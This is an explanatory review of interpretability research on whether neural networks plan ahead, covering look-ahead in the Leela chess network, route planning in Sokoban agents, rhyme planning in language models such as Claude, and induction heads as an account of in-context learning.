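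Human players and hand-written chess programs play strong chess by working through future moves. The network might do something similar inside its layers, or it might rely on many rules of thumb, such as playing a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) because of how the pieces are arranged. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of look-ahead, meaning that the network represents likely future moves and uses them to choose its current move.

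They studied a version of Leela's network with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million weights. It is a transformer whose positions are the 64 squares of the board, and information can pass between any two of them. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). The team therefore guessed that if the network represents future moves at all, it might store them on the squares those moves involve.

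### Choosing the puzzles

Many good chess moves need no look-ahead, so the team searched for positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play. They dropped a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in that line. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that each puzzle had one clear continuation to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

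In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the black king. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, delivering checkmate. Jenner and colleagues number both players' moves together, so the knight move is the first, the capture the second and the rook move the third. The first move's target square is g6, and the third move's is h4.

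Activation patching also needs a second board that differs in one relevant detail. For each puzzle, the team generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the boards on which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log-odds for it dropped by no more than 0.2, then chose the one that changed the weak network's predictions least. The alteration therefore affects something that Leela computes and the weak network does not.

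### Patching, cutting and probing

In the first experiment, the team ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. In the knight puzzle, the largest effect in the early layers came from h6, the altered square, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers it came from g6, the square whose activations the output uses to score the knight move. In the middle layers it came from h4, a square that no piece reaches until the third move.

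The same pattern held across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55 across puzzles, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The second experiment examined how information moves between squares. Each attention head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. When the team patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10%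 of puzzles, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Across the whole dataset, zeroing it had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. The team found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked information leaving that move's target square only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

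Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move. Let $h_y$ be the activations on square $y$, and let $t_1$ be the first move's target. The probe learns two matrices, $U$ and $V$, and gives each square the score

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1})$$

The probe scores squares using the same form of calculation that an attention head uses to compare two squares. After layer 12, the square with the highest score was the third move's target in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

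A forced line may be easy to guess from the board and the correct first move, so a stricter control would give a probe only a clean description of the board and that move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used this control on an image-generating model that draws its chess moves. Probes on the model's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the follow-up better than probes on the description. Like the 92%, this shows that the information is present.

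The interventions are the evidence that the network uses the look-ahead information, but they are harder to interpret than the probe. Jenner told Daniel Filan in episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP that the effects are large where they appear but do not appear in every puzzle. He also had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made the network choose a different move. Subtracting the probe's direction often made the network play worse, but so did arbitrary changes to the activations. Othello-GPT passed a harder test, in which edits to its internal board led it to produce the particular moves that the edited board allowed. The interventions on Leela show that the network needs the information stored on the future move's square, but not whether changing the future move would change the present one to match.

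### Which puzzles, and how many moves

The average of 1.88 combines different kinds of puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) separated them by which moves land on the same square. In set 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, as in the knight puzzle. In set 123, all three land on different squares. L12H12 mattered most in set 112 and much less in the others. In set 111, where all three moves land on one square, the network depended more on two heads in layer 11. In sets 122 and 123, it did not depend strongly on any single head.

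Set 112 covers the typical sacrifice, in which the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Choosing puzzles that a weak network fails also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves share a target square in 83% of the 22,500 puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. Jenner and colleagues report the remaining 17% separately, and most effects there are weaker. For L12H12 the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more harm than zeroing the one that links the third move to the first. The claim that this head carries information from a future move to the present one therefore fits sacrifices but may not fit other puzzles.

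Cruz also tested longer lines. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in set 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. The effects for the third move's target follow a similar order, so a future move's target seems to matter most when the opponent's move just before it lands on the same square as the player's previous move. L12H12 contributes at these longer distances too. A probe for the seventh move was more accurate than one on a random network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz considers looking this far ahead close to the network's limit.

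The results for the opponent's moves are hard to explain if the network looks ahead. Looking ahead requires considering the opponent's replies, yet patching the target square of the second or fourth move had no large direct effect in any set where that square was distinct. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their dataset are too obvious to need much processing. They also point out that removing information about the opponent's best reply need not lower the network's rating of its own first move, so patching might not detect the reply even if the network represents it. Probes can decode these squares to some extent.

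The evidence so far concerns a single line of play. Jenner uses "search" only for comparing several lines, which the original study did not test. In a few hand-made puzzles with two ways to force mate, he found that disrupting one left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, while disrupting both lowered it sharply. Cruz tested this more systematically on 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Altering squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other. A network that compares lines would behave this way, but a network that had learned each winning idea separately might too.

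### The pattern-recognition objection

Soon after the study appeared, a commenter on Jenner's blog post about it argued that none of the study's experiments could distinguish look-ahead from recognizing multi-move patterns. In the knight puzzle, for example, a network could learn that moving the knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

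A pattern recogniser has to use information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can land there safely. Patching h4 would therefore spoil its answer, and a probe might well find the rook move. But it would lack a general procedure. According to the reader, a network that looks ahead could combine familiar steps, such as a rook giving check and a bishop blocking it, in an arrangement it had never seen. A pattern recogniser would fail on that arrangement until it was trained on examples of it.

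Jenner replied that the two descriptions are ends of a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the trick for those exact squares only, or also its mirror image on the other side of the board, then versions in which another piece captures on g6, then checkmates by rooks in general, and eventually a procedure that works anywhere. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. His main evidence for some generality is that the same attention heads function similarly in a wide range of positions. The reader answered that the argument holds without a sharp boundary, because part of the spectrum is plainly pattern recognition and a network there would still produce every result in the study.

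Under the definition used here, a multi-move pattern can count as look-ahead if the network represents the future move and relies on it. The dispute is about the third of the four claims, which concerns how the network computes its answer. Cruz's findings partly fit both sides. A head that is involved in the third, fifth and seventh moves looks like a reusable part, but one that works mainly after sacrifices looks specialised.

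The depth of the layers involved is also hard to interpret. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports the effects of removing attention heads one at a time from Maia, another chess network that plays without search. The heads that mattered for knight forks were deeper on average when the network was set to play at a higher level. Either more calculation or finer distinctions between patterns could explain this.

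To distinguish the two accounts, the reader then tested Leela's network on composed chess problems, which composers design to be surprising. From 54,424 valid problems, the reader kept the 1,895 with exactly one winning move. The network chose that move just over half the time. If it did so by calculating, longer mates should have been harder, but it solved them more often than shorter ones.

The network's estimates of its winning chances also differed from those of a player who calculates ahead. Leela's second output, the value output, uses the same layers to estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss. The estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% for the mates the network solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. White was winning in every problem, and a player who had found the mate would have known that material no longer mattered. But where White was far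 behind in material, the average fell to roughly zero, even for the problems the network solved.

The result about length is weak evidence. As the reader noted, the composer of a short mate has fewer moves in which to be clever, so the first move is probably more surprising. The value output is better evidence, but Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that the network often gets the first move right by luck, because the right move happens to look natural. He guarded against this in his own set by removing puzzles in which the weak network gave the player's moves more than a small probability. In his puzzles, the same interventions on future squares also lowered the value output's log-odds of a win, so there the estimate does depend on the future move.

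The reader and Jenner ended up with similar views. The reader conceded that the results fit a network that mostly recognises patterns and occasionally looks ahead. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he had seen the mechanisms much less often in random positions than in the selected puzzles. In the interview he guessed that the network always does some look-ahead, but that simpler rules often determine the move without it.

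### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it gets wrong, using the logit lens. This method feeds the activations at a middle layer directly into the network's output stage. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the result shows what the network would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

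Leela rescales the residual stream itself after every addition, so activations from a middle layer are not in the form that the output stage normally receives. To adjust for this, Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of later layers to zero but kept those layers' rescaling steps. They then read a full set of move probabilities from each layer.

Playing the layers against each other at chess tests whether these readings mean something. Moves read after the first layer were rated 609, those after the sixth 993, those after the next-to-last 1,670, and those of the complete network 2,268. The readings are therefore far better than noise. But the ranking of moves at most layers has little in common with the final ranking, so the network does not pick a move early and then gradually raise its probability.

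On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the complete network solved 88.6%. In many of the others, some earlier layer had put the correct move first and later layers had demoted it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one example, White can sacrifice the queen by taking on c8 and then force mate on the back rank. The network instead takes on a7, which leaves White losing:

| Reading taken after | Queen takes c8 (wins) | Queen takes a7 (loses) |
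|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 35.1% | 58.4% |
| Layer 5 | 72.8% | 3.5% |
| Layer 11 | 58.4% | 5.4% |
| Layer 13 | 54.1% | 23.1% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 28.7% | 63.7% |

The value output gave White a 12% chance of winning in this position and 100% after the queen took on c8. The composed problems showed a similar gap. Either the network's estimate does not use a mate that its middle layers seem to have found, or the last layer suppresses the mate in both outputs.

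But a correct move at a middle layer need not come from look-ahead. The early layers often favour captures and checks regardless of what follows, and the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are mostly captures and checks. A layer could therefore rank the winning sacrifice first just because it is a capture or a check.

### Present but overridden

Sandmann and colleagues used Jenner's filters to select 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. To ensure that the network could play the rest of the line, they required it to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the game reached the position for that move. They then repeated the three look-ahead tests.

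The results were similar to those for solved puzzles. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles, as expected when the correct move starts with a lower probability. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

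A further test addresses the worry about lucky captures more directly. The team took the forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Zeroing that one weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, so in those puzzles information from the future square helped keep the correct move first. For the other 70%, the test doesn't show whether the move was first because of look-ahead through other routes or for simpler reasons.

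In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, so only that layer's MLP can displace it. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one, neither a capture nor a check. Look-ahead can therefore raise the probability of the right move without deciding which move the network plays.

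Even judged by the network's training target instead of the puzzle solutions, the last layer usually makes the output worse on the forgotten puzzles. The network was trained to predict the share of visits that each move receives when the external search explores the position. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and the next-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5% of cases. The last layer still makes the complete network much stronger overall, which suggests that its changes help in ordinary games and hurt in rare tactical positions.

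### A preference for safe play?

Sandmann and colleagues think the habit is a preference for safety. To measure it, they took evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, which score features of a position such as the safety of a king. If a move $m$ changes the score for feature $c$ by $\Delta c_m$, and layer $\ell$ gives that move probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference is the average change

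$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This is only a correlation, so the team also steered the network. For each feature, they computed the direction in the activations that most increases the final preference for it, averaged over positions from ordinary play. Steering the next-to-last layer against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats worked best, recovering 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random directions of the same kind had much less effect, so the improvement does not come from just any disturbance to the last layer.

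But the same push also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved. These had no visible solution for the last layer to override. Their share of the total gain can be worked out from the published rates. The network fails on about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles. If $F$ of these are forgotten, of which steering recovers 62.4%, then

$$0.624F + 0.344\,(1140 - F) = 519$$

which gives $F \approx 450$. About 280 of the 519 gains are therefore forgotten puzzles, and about 240, or nearly half, are puzzles that no layer had solved.

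The obvious explanation is that steering makes the network bolder in every position. The answer to a puzzle is often a sacrifice or an attack, so a player who simply sacrificed more would solve more puzzles. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles does not rule this out. The correct move tends to start with a higher probability in those puzzles, so a general push towards aggression would make it the network's top choice in more of them.

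The 34.4% could also fit the original account, because the logit lens shows only what the output stage can use directly. In some of these puzzles, the network might have found the right move by looking ahead without that move ever ranking first in a reading. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare forgotten and never-solved puzzles in which the correct move starts with the same probability. They could also steer the network in positions where a tempting sacrifice fails. If it began to play those sacrifices too, the steering would be making it more aggressive, not releasing a solution it had already found.

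*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from BT4, a newer Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a more conservative pawn capture 35.8%. The team studied extracted units instead of neurons and found one that detects White's own pawn on g2. When they removed its contribution, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They attribute the lower initial probability to the network giving too much weight to defence.

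Lin and colleagues also found that the network's two most likely moves rely mostly on different units. The sets of the hundred most influential units for each move overlap by 7% on average. This is consistent with the network assessing candidate moves side by side, but some of this separation follows from the output's design, which scores each move from its own two squares.

The g2 experiment is weaker evidence about safe play than the jump from 28.8% to 90.6% suggests. The unit is in the first layer and only marks the player's own pawns, so removing it is almost the same as taking the pawn off the board. When the team took the pawn off instead, the probability of mate rose to 91.7%. Both tests show that an apparently irrelevant pawn lowers the probability of mate, but neither shows by itself that the pawn does so by making the network cautious. The team's evidence for caution comes from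 changes in later units, such as one for queen exchanges, and steering that unit directly raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points.

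## Do puzzle-solving agents and language models plan?

Planning requires more than the look-ahead that Leela shows in some positions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions. An agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. The second condition is the hardest to test, and its clearest sign is that the agent drops or repairs a plan that would fail. Good play alone establishes none of the three, since rules of thumb can also produce good moves.

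### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a type of network called a DRC, which learned the game by trial and error and has no separate search program or model of the rules. It carries activations over from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Each layer's activations are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square.

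The team guessed that the agent would represent a plan as a set of directions, each tied to a square. They trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict two things for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board.

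When drawn on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels they first traced an obvious route that would not work, then changed to a longer one. When the team gave the agent 15 extra ticks by holding it still for five moves, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely. The closer match would also occur if the agent were just settling on a plan, good or bad. But the agent also solves more levels with extra time, and this ability appeared in training at about the same point as readable arrows.

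To test whether the agent uses the arrows, the team built 200 levels for rerouting the agent and another 200 for rerouting a box. Each level has a short and a long route to the same goal, and the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

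| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the agent | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same edit, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Reroute a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same edit, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The direction vector marked only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest itself. This test is harder than the main ones on Leela, which only disrupted information about a future move. Here the edited plan predicted a different course of action, and the agent usually took that course.

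### How the routes grow and die

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consisted only of examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by analyzing the weights of another DRC network. They found that its plans can be read without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels, each holding one number per square. Of the 96 channels in total, 59 carry parts of routes by directly recording the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square.

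The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Take the channel for pushing a box to the right, and let $a(x)$ be its activation at position $x$ along a row. Leaving out the network's gates, the update is roughly

$$a_{\text{new}}(x) = a(x) + w_f\,a(x-1) + w_b\,a(x+1) + s(x)$$

Both weights are positive. The $w_f$ term extends a route forwards from a box, and the $w_b$ term extends it backwards from a target. The last term, $s(x)$, is the signal from the board, positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. Other kernels let a route turn a corner.

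The same rule removes bad routes. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route through the $w_b$ term, square by square, until another route can take over. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. When the team cut the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

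The network revises its plans only in a fairly limited sense, since it rejects routes that run into obstacles but does not seem to compare the lengths of the remaining routes. It tends to choose short routes because they connect box and target in fewer ticks, and the team was able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the route channels had stored from earlier ticks, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the route channels by 41.3%. They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action of their choosing. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. They conclude that the probes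 had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their highest score, 99.7%, is for channels that hold only the next action, so it is little evidence about planning.

The team also used the account to make a prediction about boards far larger than the 10-by-10 ones the network had trained on. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. The team found the same kinds of kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no label.

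### Choosing "rabbit" early

A language model writes one token at a time, so it might not choose a rhyme until it reaches the end of the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses the rhyme earlier. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

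To trace the computation, the researchers built a replacement model using a method that *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes. The replacement model swaps the MLP neurons for 30 million extracted units, called features, which are easier to interpret. On this prompt, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. These features promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line and, through features for comparisons, the earlier word "like".

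The team then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break in Claude itself. Claude wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The team also injected a feature for "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it", at each position in turn. This changed the final word only when the injection was at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time.

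The 70% figure covers only how the lines end. The evidence that the rest of a line changes to fit its ending comes from individual examples, such as "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal and not just the word.

The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce Claude's activations, and Lindsey and colleagues make up the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies Claude's attention patterns for each prompt, so it can't explain why a head draws on one word and not another. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the method missed such features in the other poems or Claude does not always plan. These limitations weaken the account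 of *how* Claude plans more than the claim that it plans, because the suppression and injection experiments used the original model.

### A remembered sound or a chosen word?

The later studies appear to contradict each other. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of planning universal after tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is not universal. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a plan.

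Maar and colleagues took the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes and added it at the end of a new first line. Every model then tended to switch to the new rhyme. In one example, a line about a brick house ended in "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". But in most models the edit worked well only at the last word of the first line. A model that doesn't plan, and only retrieves the sound it has to match as it nears the end of the second line, would respond in the same way, so the edit may have changed the stored sound of the first line rather than a plan for the second.

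Their second test provides better evidence. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply that word again. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. The earlier words in the line must therefore have made that rhyme more likely. Shared subject matter could explain part of this, since a poem about darkness is likely to use "night" or "light" anyway. However, lines written under steering towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often.

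*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning. The representation must cause the model both to produce the later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The two largest models often switched to the new rhyme. But with steering on, they produced that rhyme just as often after the original second line as after the one written under steering, so the new line had not made the rhyme easier to reach.

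I don't think these results conflict as much as they seem to. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison the steering stays on, and it may be strong enough to produce the rhyme whatever words the line contains. Removing the first line, as Maar and colleagues did, makes slight preparation easier to detect. These models probably prepare for the rhyme a little but mostly choose it late. This fits the Qwen-3 circuits, in which features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

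Planning one word ahead is easier to find. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 gets over 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always choose "a". Suppressing the features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors, even in mid-sized models. Maar and colleagues also found that steering the answer changed the article in all 23 models.

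### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated presence from use at the line break. Linear probes there could predict the coming rhyme word, and in the largest model of each of three families they did clearly better than probes one token later. The team then replaced the activations at one position, in all layers, with those from a poem with a different rhyme, and counted how often the new rhyme appeared:

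| Model | Replaced at last word of first line | Replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ten smaller models scored 7% or less at the line break. The rhyme was often decodable there, but only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. Five of its attention heads, around layer 30, copy the information from the last word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but steering with more data gave the same result for the three largest models.

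Even in Gemma-3-27B, this might not be a plan. The heads could be copying the sound to match to a more convenient place before any word has been selected. The Claude experiments are better evidence of a plan, because a stored sound could not make a line end in "green" when the first line ends in "grab it".

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, shows that the Claude result could have come out differently. He injected features for a rhyme word at the line break in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 lines, the model wrote the injected word as the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed 11 of 1,260 rhymes, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin also found that random directions have the most influence just before the final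 word. A sharp peak at one position is therefore not evidence of planning by itself. The Claude result is important because the peak came several words before the rhyme.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model had improvised. They report that the same model sometimes plans on short programming tasks. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which Python writes as `x[1]`. Suppressing a feature that promotes "1" made the model close a bracket early and leave out the "1".

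That is weak evidence for planning. The rest of the expression cannot follow once the bracket is closed, so any edit that closed it would also have removed the "1". The only link between the feature and the later token is that the feature's output direction favours "1", which could reflect a general association with list positions.

Other tasks supply the goal in the prompt. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies requests such as writing a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope". It reports that the model nearly always produces the exact length when asked for fewer than 11 words, and it identifies attention heads that count down. This tests whether a model can write towards a given ending, but not whether it chooses one.

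### Why the Sokoban case is stronger

For the Sokoban agent, all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions have causal support, and the weights show how the agent extends and prunes routes. That account applies to any board, whereas the graph for the carrot couplet describes one prompt. In Claude, the first and third conditions have good support on a small number of poems, but the second has almost none. "Habit" replaced "rabbit" because the experimenters suppressed "rabbit", not because Claude foresaw a problem with its line. Researchers could test the second condition by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and checking whether the features for the planned ending change before Claude reaches it.

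The gap exists partly because the Sokoban network is easier to study. It has one set of numbers per square, so the experimenters knew where to look for a plan, and the game defines what a bad plan is. Researchers studying how a language model writes a poem have neither advantage. The negative results are also a poor guide to what the largest current models do, because most come from far smaller models and the one-word planning in Qwen-3 improved with size.

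## Do induction heads explain learning from the prompt?

Language models can use material in a prompt that they never saw in training. If an invented surname has already appeared in a story, a model can usually complete it when given the first part again. After a few lines that pair countries with their capitals, it can supply the capital of another country. Both are examples of in-context learning, since the model's weights don't change. The best-known explanation is a circuit of two attention heads that copies patterns. Researchers at Anthropic identified this circuit in very small models in 2021, and in 2022 they proposed that heads of this kind might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

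### Two heads that copy a pattern

If a text contains A B and later another A, the circuit predicts B. Take the start of *Harry Potter*, where the model reads the surname "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up for the second time, the circuit works as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has copied information from each position to the next one. The position of the first "ley" therefore carries a mark that "urs" came before it.
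2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for a position whose mark matches the current token, and finds the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" from there, which raises the logit for "ley" as the next token.

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query $q_j$, computed at the current position $j$, with a key $k_i$ computed at each position $i$ up to that point. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight it gives to position $i$ is

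$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{\,q_j \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{m \le j} e^{\,q_j \cdot k_m}}$$

The head then mixes the values $v_i$, which hold the content to be copied, in those proportions. In an induction head, the query represents the current token $x_j$, the value represents $x_i$, and the key represents the preceding token, $x_{i-1}$. The weight is therefore large where $x_{i-1} = x_j$. An earlier layer must first bring information about $x_{i-1}$ to position $i$, so the circuit needs at least two layers. It works for any A and B, including random tokens that have never appeared together.

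In larger models, tracing the weights in this way is much harder, so researchers identify induction heads by what they do. They give the model $s$ random tokens, repeat the sequence, and measure how much attention each head pays to the token that the circuit would copy:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

A high score does not show that the head works by the two-step method. *Some common confusion about induction heads* also points out that copying is one of the few useful things a head can do with random text. The same head might do something more complicated on ordinary text.

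### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, and much of the later dispute comes from treating them as one. The first is how much easier text becomes to predict as the model reads more of it. If $L_t$ is the average loss at the $t$-th token, the usual measure is the token-loss difference

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The second is few-shot performance, meaning accuracy on a task that the prompt sets by giving examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of few-shot task. In an extractive task, such as "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer ("pen") appears in the prompt. An abstractive task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", requires an answer that the prompt doesn't contain ("Cairo"). Copying from the prompt can't produce "Cairo", although it could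 help with the format.

### The case from 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the token-loss difference. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters, and offered six arguments:

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Correlation | All sizes with more than one layer |
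| Making induction heads easier to form brings the improvement forward | Intervention on the design | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Ablation | One to six layers |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | Up to 13 billion parameters |
| The mechanism can be read from the weights and should help | Reverse engineering | Small, without MLPs |
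| Measurements look alike in small and large models | Analogy | All sizes |

The first argument is that induction heads formed at the same point in training as the token-loss difference grew. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. (A loss 0.4 nats lower means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.) The models also began to make the mistakes one would expect from copying. For example, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a text that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

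Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that both changes could have a common cause. For example, the model might at this point learn to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To get beyond correlation, they changed the design so that each head could mix a position's key with the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

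The network learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a single head can match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models showed it sooner. This is good evidence that access to the preceding token matters, but the change would help any mechanism that needs that access, not just induction heads.

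The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The result was less clear in models with MLPs, because a head's contribution may depend on how the MLPs use its output. The team had no ablations for the main series of larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and presented the claim about large models as a hypothesis with indirect support.

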